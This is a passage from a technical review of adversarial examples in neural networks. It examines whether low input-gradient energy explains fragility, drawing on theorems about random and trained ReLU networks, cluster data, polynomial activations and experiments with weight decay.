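The same sum appears in two other models in the paper. One has a very wide, frozen random hidden layer. The other is a network linearised around its starting weights, for targets in which $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. If the linearised model keeps the untrained network's output, the test error stays the same on average but the energy rises by exactly the energy of that output. Simulations with 450 inputs and up to 1,500 hidden units matched this prediction. Two models can therefore be equally accurate but differ in energy, so the trade-off does not always hold.

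This result doesn't refute the smoothing version of the boundary link, in which the learned boundary misses a thin strip of the other class. When an attacker pushes an input into that strip, the correct answer changes but the output doesn't, so energy, which measures only changes in the output, misses the error. Dohmatob and Bietti acknowledge that energy approximates the error under attack only when the model is nearly perfect to begin with. Their setting also differs from image classification. They study two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a regression target, where any change in the output matters, whereas a classifier's label changes only when the score crosses zero.

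### The same energy in more dimensions

How easy a function with a given energy is to attack depends on the input dimension. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues study attacks that may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. The best such attack moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient entry, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries (the $\ell_1$ norm). With random noise, the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel.

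Standard initialisation gives each first-layer weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. The Euclidean norm of a logit's gradient then doesn't depend on the input dimension $d$, while its $\ell_1$ norm grows as $\sqrt d$. For a gradient of norm 1 with random Gaussian entries, an attack that can change each input number by up to $\epsilon=0.01$ moves the score by about 0.44 on a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, and by about 3.5 on a 256 by 256 one. The energy is 1 in both cases. The Euclidean robust radius for a given score is also the same, but changing every input number by 0.01 produces a perturbation with eight times the Euclidean length in the larger image.

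Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this scaling for untrained ReLU networks of many architectures, then tested whether it holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but without strong regularisation the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient still grew as $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with it.

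This experiment also gives evidence about whether training prefers low-energy functions. A network for the largest images could average the 64 copies of each pixel and then behave exactly like a network for the original images. Its $\ell_1$ norm would be the same as the original's, and its energy would be 64 times lower. The measured growth implies that the squared gradient hardly fell in the trained networks. The differences between copies are off-data directions, so a strong preference for low data-weighted energy should have removed the sensitivity to them. The networks were fragile partly because their energy was higher than it needed to be.

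Gradient norms on training data can also poorly predict those on new data. As training continued in these experiments, the loss gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. The logit gradients may not have done the same, because shrinking residuals also reduce the loss gradient. The result is still a reason to measure energy on test inputs before drawing conclusions about attacks on them.

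### Small gradients and steady gradients

People call a function smooth when its gradient is small or when its gradient hardly changes from place to place. A small gradient protects a classifier, but a steady one makes it easier to attack, because the direction that lowers the score at the starting point keeps lowering it all the way to the boundary.

The best-known early account of adversarial examples is based on the second property. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. It added that engineers choose components such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easy to train.

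Many small changes can add up in a linear score $w\cdot x$. Let every weight be $\pm1/\sqrt d$, so that the energy $\|w\|^2$ is 1 for any dimension $d$, and let every entry of the input be $\pm1$. If the signs of the weights and the entries are unrelated, the score is typically about 1 in size. Suppose it is exactly 1. The attacker moves every entry by the same small amount, against the sign of its weight.

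| Dimensions | Length of input | Change needed per entry | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

In 10,000 dimensions, changing each entry by 1% brings the score to zero, and going further in the same direction flips the label. A random change of the same length typically moves the score by only 0.01.

High dimension and linearity don't by themselves make a classifier fragile. If every entry of the input had the same sign as its weight, the score in 10,000 dimensions would be 100, and the attacker would have to change each entry by 1, which is the entry's entire size. The example above is fragile because its score is tiny compared with $\|w\|\,\|x\|$, the largest score an input of that length could have. A maximum-margin classifier on widely separated classes, for example, is linear and robust.

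Experiments in the 2014 paper support the claim that one straight step is often enough to cause an error. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, changes of 0.25 per pixel produced error rates of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network (a nonlinear network with piecewise linear units). The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Training it with random noise of a similar size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as would be expected if the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

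Goodfellow and colleagues contrasted these models with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points. Its error rate under the same attack was 55.4%, and its confidence dropped sharply on the images it got wrong. In this respect it resembles the lowest-energy classifiers of the previous section, whose scores return to an average value away from the labelled points, whereas a linear score keeps growing. The linear and low-energy explanations therefore lead to different predictions about confidence far from the data, even though a linear function is harmonic and can be the exact energy minimiser between two parallel sheets.

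The two explanations are closest to each other on Gaussian inputs. For these inputs, a function's variance is at most its energy. This is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2023) uses for a different purpose. Linear functions reach equality, so they have the lowest energy for a given variance. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of the boundary, while a typical input has length $\sqrt d$. Minimising energy therefore does produce a fragile classifier in this case.

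But any other classifier that splits Gaussian inputs evenly is at least as fragile. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, of all boundaries that split the inputs evenly, a flat one through the origin has the smallest share of inputs within any given distance of it. The fragility comes from how the inputs fill the space, so choosing a function with more energy would not reduce it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that image datasets don't fill their space this way, since neighbouring pixels become more correlated as resolution increases.

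### Attacks on random networks

Several groups have proved versions of the linear explanation for networks with random weights. All the proofs require that the output is not too large and that the gradient is not too small and stays nearly constant over the distance the attacker has to move the input.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a particularly short version of the argument. Suppose the output at $x$ is at most $a$ in size, the gradient norm there is at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$. The gradient norm then stays above $2C/3$ throughout that ball. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance $2a/C$ moves the output by at least

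$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3},$$

which is enough to change its sign. The difficult part is proving that a network meets these conditions.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analyzed inputs of length $\sqrt d$. With high probability, the output is of order 1 and the gradient norm is at least a constant. For smooth activation functions, the gradient changes by only about $R/\sqrt d$ over a distance $R$, up to logarithmic factors. One gradient step of constant length therefore flips the output's sign, even though the input has length $\sqrt d$. Their proof also covers ReLU networks, with a limit on how fast the width can grow with the dimension. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the width limit by proving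 only that the function is nearly linear along the gradient direction, which is all the attack requires.

Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyse because their gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that these jumps are small in total near a typical input, for networks of fixed depth whose layer widths are not too different. The attack again has length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Daniely and Mehalel prove the same length for convolutional networks with smooth activations, with probability at least 0.95. This length is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear function requires a change of that order.

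Bartlett and colleagues also found an exception that fits the first-order formula. When the depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random ReLU network has a constant probability of computing a nearly constant function. The gradient of such a function is so small relative to its output that no small attack can flip the output's sign.

Random networks only partly support the energy proposal. The formulas of Bubeck and colleagues imply that, on Gaussian inputs, a wide random two-layer ReLU network has only about 1.5 times the lowest energy possible for its variance. It is therefore close to an energy minimiser and easy to attack. But the isoperimetric argument applies here too, so most of this fragility would remain whatever function replaced the network. An untrained network's outputs also can't be judged right or wrong, so an adversarial example in these theorems is a small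 change to the input that flips the sign of the output.

Training greatly changes both the scores and the gradients. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear, as random ones are. One-step attacks succeed on trained networks, which suggests that these networks are often nearly linear, at least over the distances the attacks cover.

### Where energy misleads

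Energy is an average of the squared gradient norm over inputs, so it can stay the same even when a small fraction of inputs is much easier to attack. Suppose every input has a score of 1. If the gradient norm is 1 everywhere, the energy is 1 and a first-order attack must move each input by one unit to reach the boundary. If the gradient norm is 10 at 1% of the inputs and zero at the rest, the energy is still 1, but a first-order attack can reach the boundary from that 1% by moving only 0.1 units.

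Using the largest slope anywhere instead of the average can make a function seem easier to attack than it is. Dohmatob and Bietti give the example of a quadratic function that varies along only one of $d$ directions. Within the ball where Gaussian inputs typically lie, its largest slope is $\sqrt d$ times the root-mean-square slope. In 10,000 dimensions, a certificate based on the largest slope would be a hundred times too pessimistic for a typical input.

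The average and worst-case slopes can also be close. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, found that in wide random ReLU networks without biases, the steepest Euclidean slope anywhere is only about $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ times the slope at a fixed input, ignoring constant factors, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. For 100 layers this is about 2.4. In contrast, the spheres in the previous section have very low energy overall but a slope of 996 next to the inner class.

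Curvature is probably the more serious omission for the proposal. Suppose that the score at distance $t$ from a training point, along some line, is

$$f(t)=1-100\,t^2 .$$

The gradient at the training point is zero, so the point adds nothing to the data-weighted energy, and the first-order formula gives it an infinite robust radius. The boundary is actually at most 0.1 away. Adding a slope of 1 toward the boundary gives a first-order radius of 1, but the actual distance is about 0.095, so the slope has little effect on it.

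A network could therefore have low data-weighted energy and still be fragile if its scores were flat at the data and fell steeply just beyond. This is the clearest way the first-order argument could fail in the proposal's favour. It requires high curvature, whereas the linear explanation requires very little, so the two can't both be the main reason for the same attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms closely predicted vulnerability to changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range across networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. Steep drops just beyond the data seem to play a minor part at that scale.

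### Energy relative to the margin

Rescaling the scores changes the energy but not the boundary, so comparisons between networks should use relative energy, the energy divided by the squared margin. This ratio has a direct meaning for attacks. Suppose every training point has a margin of at least $\gamma$, and let $r_i$ be the first-order radius at point $i$. In the two-class case,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{r_i^2}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 .$$

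If the right-hand side is 4, at most 4% of the training points can have a first-order radius below 0.1. Ignoring curvature, low relative energy therefore limits the share of fragile training points.

On the 500-dimensional spheres, the classifier with the lowest volume-weighted energy fails this test badly. Its steep slope at the inner sphere gives it a relative data-weighted energy of about 496,000 when the two classes have equal numbers of examples. The first-order radius for the inner class is 0.0010, close to the true value of 0.0014. Training that kept data-weighted energy low would avoid this function, though not every function with the same boundary.

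Munn and colleagues use a similar ratio to bound the error on new data rather than the error under attack. Their bound adds to the training error a term that grows with the square root of the energy divided by the margin. They assume that the data satisfy a Poincaré inequality. This assumption fails if the classes occupy regions separated by a gap, because a function could then take a different constant value on each region and have zero data-weighted energy. They consider the assumption reasonable for images, since one image can usually morph smoothly into another.

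As stated, the bound can't hold for every differentiable function. The narrow spikes from the previous section are a counterexample. They fit the training set with a margin of 1 and have almost no energy, even when it is weighted by the full data distribution, but they don't generalise. The proof appears to count the values an output can take at one input, but it needs to count the combinations of values across the training set. The result probably needs a further restriction, such as a limit on how steep the function can be.

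The accompanying measurements don't depend on the bound. Munn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 100,000 steps and found that its energy grew throughout, but its energy divided by the margin did not. If they divided by the margin itself, the margin must have grown as fast as the energy, so energy divided by the squared margin fell. By the first-order formula, training would then have moved the boundary further from a typical training image, even though the energy rose.

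## Do theorems show that training misses more robust solutions?

Theorems show that training misses more robust solutions for two-layer ReLU networks on certain idealised data. The proof by Vardi and colleagues mentioned in the first section covers attacks on the training examples, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples. In the simplest example of these theorems, the fragile networks that training finds have more Dirichlet energy than the robust ones it misses, whereas the low-energy proposal requires them to have less.

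### Nearly orthogonal data

Vardi and colleagues study $m$ training examples of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The examples must point in nearly orthogonal directions. If $p$ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples, the theorem requires

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

In 10,000 dimensions this allows 3,333 exactly orthogonal examples. Random examples are only roughly orthogonal, and the limit on their number is much lower, of order $\sqrt d/\log d$.

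A robust network for such data has one hidden unit per example. Each unit's weight vector points toward its own example, and a negative bias keeps the other examples from activating the unit. An attacker has to move an example by a distance proportional to $\sqrt d$ to change its label. No network can do better by more than a constant factor, because the examples are only about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart.

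Training does not find this network. With the logistic or exponential loss and infinitely small steps, the maximum-margin bias leads to weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to their norm. Vardi and colleagues prove that for every such network, a single perturbation

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$$

changes the label of every training example. The attacker subtracts it from examples of class +1 and adds it to examples of class −1. If each class has a fixed share of the examples, the length of $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.

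Frei and colleagues replace the single examples with $k$ clusters. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, and each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise. They prove that, with at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, the trained network classifies almost all new examples correctly. A perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ nevertheless changes almost all of these labels, even though there is a network that withstands any perturbation up to $\sqrt d/8$. These results hold for any network width and starting weights, as long as training reaches a small enough loss. The same perturbation also works on every network that training might reach. Real attacks likewise often work on many inputs at once and often transfer from one network to another.

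The first-order conditions explain why this happens. Under them, the weight vector of hidden unit $j$ is a sum of training inputs,

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i ,$$

where $v_j$ is the unit's output weight, $\lambda_i\ge0$ is zero for every example whose margin is above the minimum, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates the unit and 0 if it does not. Frei and colleagues show that the units with positive output weights together have a substantial component toward every cluster of class +1, and the units with negative output weights toward every cluster of class −1. A perturbation with a small component along every cluster direction therefore changes many contributions to the score at once.

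If a unit is inactive at the example under attack, a small increase in its input may not change its output, so Vardi and colleagues split the perturbation into two parts in their proof. For an example of class +1, the first part brings every unit with a negative output weight up to its threshold. The second pushes these units past their thresholds until the score falls from +1 to −1.

### One hundred clusters in 10,000 dimensions

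Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with orthogonal centres $\mu_j$ of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions. One way to classify them is to add up all the cluster directions:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{100}y_j\,\frac{\mu_j\cdot x}{10{,}000} .$$

At a centre, that cluster's own term is +1 or −1 and all the others are zero, so every centre has a margin of 1. The gradient is a sum of 100 orthogonal vectors of length 0.01, so its length is $\sqrt{100}\times0.01=0.1$. An attacker who moves against the gradient therefore brings the score to zero at a distance of $1/0.1=10$.

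The robust alternative has one thresholded unit per cluster:

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{100}y_j\left[\frac{2\,\mu_j\cdot x}{10{,}000}-1\right]_+ .$$

At a centre, the unit for that centre has an input of 2 − 1 = 1, and every other unit has an input of −1 and is off. The margin is again 1, but only one unit contributes to the gradient, which has length 0.02 and squared length 0.0004. The score reaches zero at a distance of 50. To get the opposite label, the attacker must also switch on a unit of the other class, which requires moving at least as far as the midpoint between the two centres, about 71 away. Since the centres are 141 apart, no classifier can give both of them a larger robust radius.

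Training favours small weights, measured here by half their squared norm, excluding biases, after rescaling the weights to minimise it without changing the classifier's output. The summed classifier needs two ReLU units, one for positive and one for negative scores, each contributing 0.1 to this measure. The thresholded classifier needs 100 units, each contributing 0.02. The table also includes a classifier with one unit per cluster but no thresholds, which Vardi and colleagues use as an illustration. Its squared gradient is calculated for slightly noisy inputs, which switch on about half of the units for other clusters.

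| Classifier | Squared gradient | Distance to a score of zero | Weight cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.01 | 10 | 0.2 |
| One unit per cluster, no threshold | about 0.005 | 14 | 1 |
| One thresholded unit per cluster | 0.0004 | 50 | 2 |

The classifier with the smallest norm in the table has 25 times the energy of the most robust one, and an attacker can bring its score to zero by moving the input only a fifth as far. Both theorems also include the biases in the norm, which raises the thresholded classifier's norm to about 100 and leaves the summed classifier's norm unchanged.

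The sum of orthogonal vectors is shorter than their combined length. Fifty vectors of length 0.01 have a combined length of 0.5 if each has its own unit, but their sum has a length of only 0.07. This reduction grows with the number of clusters, but the summed classifier also becomes more fragile, because its score reaches zero at a distance of $\sqrt{d/k}$. With only two clusters, that distance is 71, which is the best possible.

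Weighting the energy by volume gives the same ranking. In a ball of radius 100 around the origin, the summed classifier has a squared gradient of 0.01 everywhere. The thresholded classifier is flat in nearly all of the ball, because a unit is active only where the component along its centre exceeds 50, and that component is about 1 at a typical point.

Minimising the volume-weighted energy exactly would also give a robust classifier on this data. As described earlier, if the labels are fixed on small balls and the classes are equally common, the lowest-energy function resembles a nearest-neighbour rule in high dimensions. Its boundary would lie about 71 from each centre, although its scores would be close to zero over most of that distance. Frei and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands much larger perturbations than the trained network when the clusters are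 tight. The trained network is therefore fragile here because training favours something other than low volume-weighted energy.

The theorems assume infinitely small steps, so they leave out the tendency of larger steps to favour flat minima. That tendency would probably not lead training to the more robust classifier in this example. If a single active unit with output weight $a$ gives an input of length 100 a score of 1, the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the weights is about $100^2a^2+1/a^2$, which is at least 200. Both the summed and the thresholded classifier can reach this lower bound at every centre, so their flattest versions are equally flat.

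### Averaging within a finite training time

Both theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses gradient descent step by step. The data form $k$ clusters with exactly orthogonal centres, and the network trains only its first layer, starting from very small weights. After roughly $1/h$ steps, where $h$ is the learning rate, every unit with a positive output weight points close to the equally weighted sum of all the class +1 centres, and units with a negative output weight do the same for class −1. This lasts for a number of steps that grows almost exponentially with $\sqrt k$. During that time the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but an attack of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ succeeds on nearly all of them.

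For $k$ clusters, the proof requires at least on the order of $k^{10}$ dimensions and $k^7$ training examples. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions. Li and colleagues do not think these conditions are necessary, and the same averaging occurred in their simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

They also looked for averaging in a network trained on photographs. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and retrained only the last two layers of a pre-trained ResNet-18 to tell the groups apart. The units for each group aligned about equally with the average feature vectors of all five classes in it. When they retrained the same layers with the original ten labels, the units aligned mainly with single classes.

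### Finer labels and a different activation

Li and colleagues proved that if the network learns to predict the cluster instead of the class, each unit points toward a single centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

Finer labels do not guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the summed classifier, because each cluster's unit also points partly toward the other clusters in its class. Gradient descent avoids this network, apparently because it requires larger weights. With 50 clusters per class, its weight vectors are about seven times as long as those of the robust network with the same margin. A preference for small weights thus leads to a fragile network when the labels distinguish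 only the two classes, but to a robust one when they distinguish the clusters.

Li and colleagues found that training ResNet-18 with ten-class labels also made its two-class predictions more robust. They trained networks from scratch on MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two classes, and on the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten labels kept higher accuracy as the attacks grew larger. But ten labels are far from enough, since the maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was trained to tell all ten digits apart and was still very fragile.

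Changing the activation function can have the same effect as finer labels. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* introduces a polynomial ReLU, which replaces a unit's usual output with

$$\frac{[w\cdot x]_+^{\,p}}{\|w\|^{p-1}} .$$

For an input of length 1, this is the ReLU output multiplied by the $(p-1)$th power of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. A unit that points at one centre keeps its full ReLU output on that cluster. A unit that points at the average of 50 orthogonal centres has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them, so with $p=3$ its output is 2% of the ReLU value.

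Summing clusters in one unit then no longer reduces the weight penalty. To give $n$ orthogonal clusters a score of 1, a shared unit needs a penalty proportional to $n^{p/2}$, while separate units need a total penalty proportional to $n$. The shared unit has the smaller penalty for an ordinary ReLU, where $p=1$. The penalties are equal at $p=2$, and separate units have the smaller one when $p$ is above 2. Attacks that spread over many clusters also become ineffective. If an attacker raises the inputs of 50 opposing units by 0.02 each, the score changes by 1 with an ordinary ReLU but by only 0.0004 with $p=3$.

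The 2024 paper conjectured that gradient descent from small starting weights finds the summed classifier if the network uses an ordinary ReLU, and separate units if $p\ge3$. The reasoning is that early in training, while the weights are tiny and mainly change direction, each unit turns toward a weighted sum of the examples that activate it. With an ordinary ReLU, these examples all have equal weight, so the unit turns toward the class average. With $p=3$, an example's weight is proportional to its squared cosine with the unit, so the unit tends to turn toward whichever centre is already closest.

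Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their setting. Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other half for $p>2$ in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model, here the clusters). They assume tight clusters, equal numbers of examples per cluster, small starting weights, infinitely small steps and the squared loss. They also prove that no classifier can reliably withstand attacks of $\sqrt2/2$ times the length of the centres, which is 71 in the example above. The trained network comes arbitrarily close to this limit as the clusters become tighter.

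The simulation had 12 clusters in one class and 8 in the other, in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all remained fragile. A network with the polynomial ReLU and $p=3$ was nearly as robust as possible. The results on real images in the 2024 paper are less clear-cut. For networks trained to tell odd from even digits on MNIST, higher values of $p$ improved robustness, even though the units did not line up with individual digits. The hidden layers of these higher-$p$ networks represented the images in more varied ways than those of the ReLU network, which may explain part of the improvement.

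These results limit what one can conclude from the theorems about ReLU networks. In both cases training favours small weights, but the activation determines which functions small weights can represent. At a cluster centre in the example, the network with $p=3$ has a squared gradient of about 0.0009, less than a tenth of the summed classifier's. Changing the activation therefore both lowers the energy and improves robustness.

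### When training heads for the robust solution

Training can also be heading for the most robust boundary and take an extremely long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied perhaps the smallest case possible, with two training points on a line, at −1 and +1, and two ReLU units:

$$f(x)=[w_1x+b_1]_+-[w_2x+b_2]_+ .$$

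The most robust boundary is at zero. A theorem shows that gradient descent approaches it, but that for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps.

Once each unit responds to only one training point, the boundary lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2} .$$

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like $\ln t$. If the biases start at zero, the boundary begins in the ideal position, quickly moves away from it and then slowly returns.

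The practical loss of robustness is modest here. For example, with initial weights of 2.5 and −0.5, initial biases of zero, and a learning rate of 0.05, the update rules give a boundary at about 0.08 after a million steps, so the nearer training point has a robust radius of 0.92 instead of 1. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of zero would take more than $e^{100}$ steps. This confirms that the slow convergence known from linear classifiers also occurs in a nonlinear network. But an 8% loss is small compared with the fivefold difference in the cluster example, so such slow convergence does not seem enough to explain adversarial examples.

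### Steepness left over from initialisation

Training may also leave a network fragile by never changing some of its weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies training data that lie in a flat subspace with $\ell$ off-data directions. Gradient descent leaves the first-layer weights along those directions at their random starting values, so these values determine how sensitive the trained network is to input changes in those directions.

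With standard initialisation, each first-layer weight has variance $1/d$. Melamed and colleagues proved that with high probability the squared off-data gradient is within a factor of two of

$$\frac{\text{active units}}{\text{all units}}\times\frac{\ell}{d} .$$

If half the units are active and 90% of directions are off-data, this is 0.45, and its square root gives a slope of about 0.67. An input with 10,000 entries of size 1 has a length of 100. If its score is 1, the first-order robust radius is at most about 1.5, or 1.5% of the input's length.

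This first-order estimate does not guarantee a successful attack, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a perturbation in a single off-data direction can change the label of any input in the data subspace. The theorem covers only narrow networks. When 9,000 of 10,000 directions are off-data, it allows at most about 20 hidden units, a limit they attribute to their proof technique. Its bound on the size of the perturbation is also loose. If the score is 1 and a quarter of the units are both active and pushing toward the other label, the bound is about 48, far larger than the first-order estimate.

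Smaller starting weights reduce the problem, since dividing them by ten divides the off-data gradient by ten. Weight decay shrinks this gradient too, but more gradually, as in the earlier linear example.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on MNIST images restricted to their 32 main directions of variation, which leaves 752 of 784 directions off-data. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained three-layer networks and attacked 200 images. Smaller starting weights made the networks harder to attack along off-data directions and when the attack could use any direction, but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 data directions. The leftover starting weights therefore seem to account for much of the fragility at the standard initialisation, but a separate weakness remains along the data directions.

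This mechanism would explain why inserting constant pixels into images made networks more fragile in the first section's experiment. Under this mechanism, training leaves energy in the network that it could remove without affecting the fit, and removing it makes the network more robust. The proposal requires the opposite relation, in which lower energy makes networks less robust.

Weight decay can both help and harm robustness. It removes leftover off-data weights, which lowers the energy and makes the network more robust. But among the functions that fit clustered data, it favours the summed classifier, which has more energy and is easier to attack. Which effect is larger in a practical network probably depends on how many off-data directions the inputs have and how many separate patterns make up each class.

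### How far these results reach

Frei and colleagues' theorem places severe conditions on the data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, their assumption requires more than a million dimensions even for two clusters. In the example with 100 clusters, the theorem applies only if each cluster has a radius of at most about 0.24, although the centres are 141 apart. The mechanism itself works with much more noise. With a standard deviation of 1, the summed classifier's scores vary by only about 0.1 around +1 and −1, so the classifier would still be accurate and fragile.

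Simulations also suggest the phenomenon extends beyond the theorems. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random points with random labels in up to 1,000 dimensions. They used as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples, or about 32,000 in the largest case, while their theorem covers only about $\sqrt d$. At least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest one, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the network's labels for all of these. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. To approach the limit the theory describes, the researchers kept raising the learning rate until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, which ordinary training does not do.

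Real images lie closer to a flat subspace than their number of pixels suggests, though not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST and in 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Images still vary a little along the remaining directions, so training does change the weights along them, but slowly. Whether a similar theorem holds for curved data surfaces is an open problem.

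The number of clusters matters even more when applying the cluster theorems to images. With $k$ clusters, a summed classifier is less robust than the best possible one by a factor of about $0.71\sqrt k$. For ten clusters the factor is only 2.2, so averaging ten object classes into two groups would not make a network extremely fragile. A factor of 20 would require about 800 clusters. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine many localised features of an object into one fragile feature, in ways more complicated than averaging. If so, $k$ would be the number of features, which could be far larger than the number of classes. Their theorem does not cover this case.

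## Do networks with lower energy resist attacks better in experiments?

If low energy makes networks fragile, lowering it further should reduce robust accuracy. If the ratio of margin to gradient is a good guide to robustness, lowering energy relative to the margin should increase robust accuracy. Researchers have lowered energy indirectly, mainly through weight decay, and directly, by adding a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss. Weight decay has usually improved robust accuracy a little, and direct penalties have improved it a great deal. Both results count against the proposal, although some of the experiments are much weaker evidence than others.

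AutoAttack, a widely used suite that combines several kinds of attack, reduces nearly all models without robust training to below 10% accuracy, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Making such a network more fragile would barely change its robust accuracy, so a test of the proposal needs weaker attacks or a measurement of the robust radius. Robust accuracy can also make a useless classifier look good. A classifier that gives every image the same label has zero energy, and no attack can change its output. On ten equally common classes, it scores 10% under any attack, which is higher than most ordinary networks score under AutoAttack. Experiments therefore need to report clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, alongside robust accuracy.

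### Weight decay

The clearest case for weight decay comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, measure robustness by the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative. For two classes of equal size, they show that this distance is

$$d=\tfrac12\,D\cos\theta ,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the average images of the two classes and $\theta$ is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining those averages. If $D=10$, an untilted boundary has an average distance of 5. A boundary tilted by 84 degrees has an average distance of only about 0.5, though it may separate the training images better.

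Tilting also raises the energy. If the boundary lies midway between the two average images and their scores are −1 and +1, the weight vector has length $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance from each average image to the boundary, so the energy is $1/d^2$. The tilted boundary therefore has about 100 times the energy of the untilted one. Among linear classifiers with these scores at the class averages, a classifier has lower energy exactly when its average distance is larger.

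Weight decay reduces the tilt by changing how much each example influences training. When scores are large, the examples with the smallest margins have the most influence. Weight decay keeps the scores small, so examples the classifier already gets right continue to push the boundary away. In the limit of very strong decay, all examples have equal influence and the weight vector points from one class average to the other.

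This solution is the most robust linear classifier by Tanay and Griffin's measure, but in the earlier example with 100 clusters it is the summed classifier, which is only a fifth as robust as the thresholded network. The linear analysis therefore does not guarantee that weight decay makes a network more robust.

Tanay and Griffin tested weight decay by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with decay coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.1. The stronger decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. They then altered one image of each digit until the network classified it with high confidence as a chosen wrong digit. The network with stronger decay required larger changes, and these changes looked more meaningful to people. Ten images are a very small test, but the researchers rescaled each network's outputs to the same typical confidence before attacking, which kept differences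 in typical confidence from skewing the comparison. They add that weight decay seemed to help less as networks became more nonlinear.

Earlier evidence was less favourable. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes a brief trial of a penalty on the absolute values of the first-layer weights. A coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% training error, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, considered this too little evidence to dismiss the method. They tested it on the 2014 paper's logistic regression, which separates the digits 3 and 7 and has a 99% error rate when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.25. They trained the model with weight decay, starting from weights equal to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The error rate under the same attack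 fell to 59%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%.

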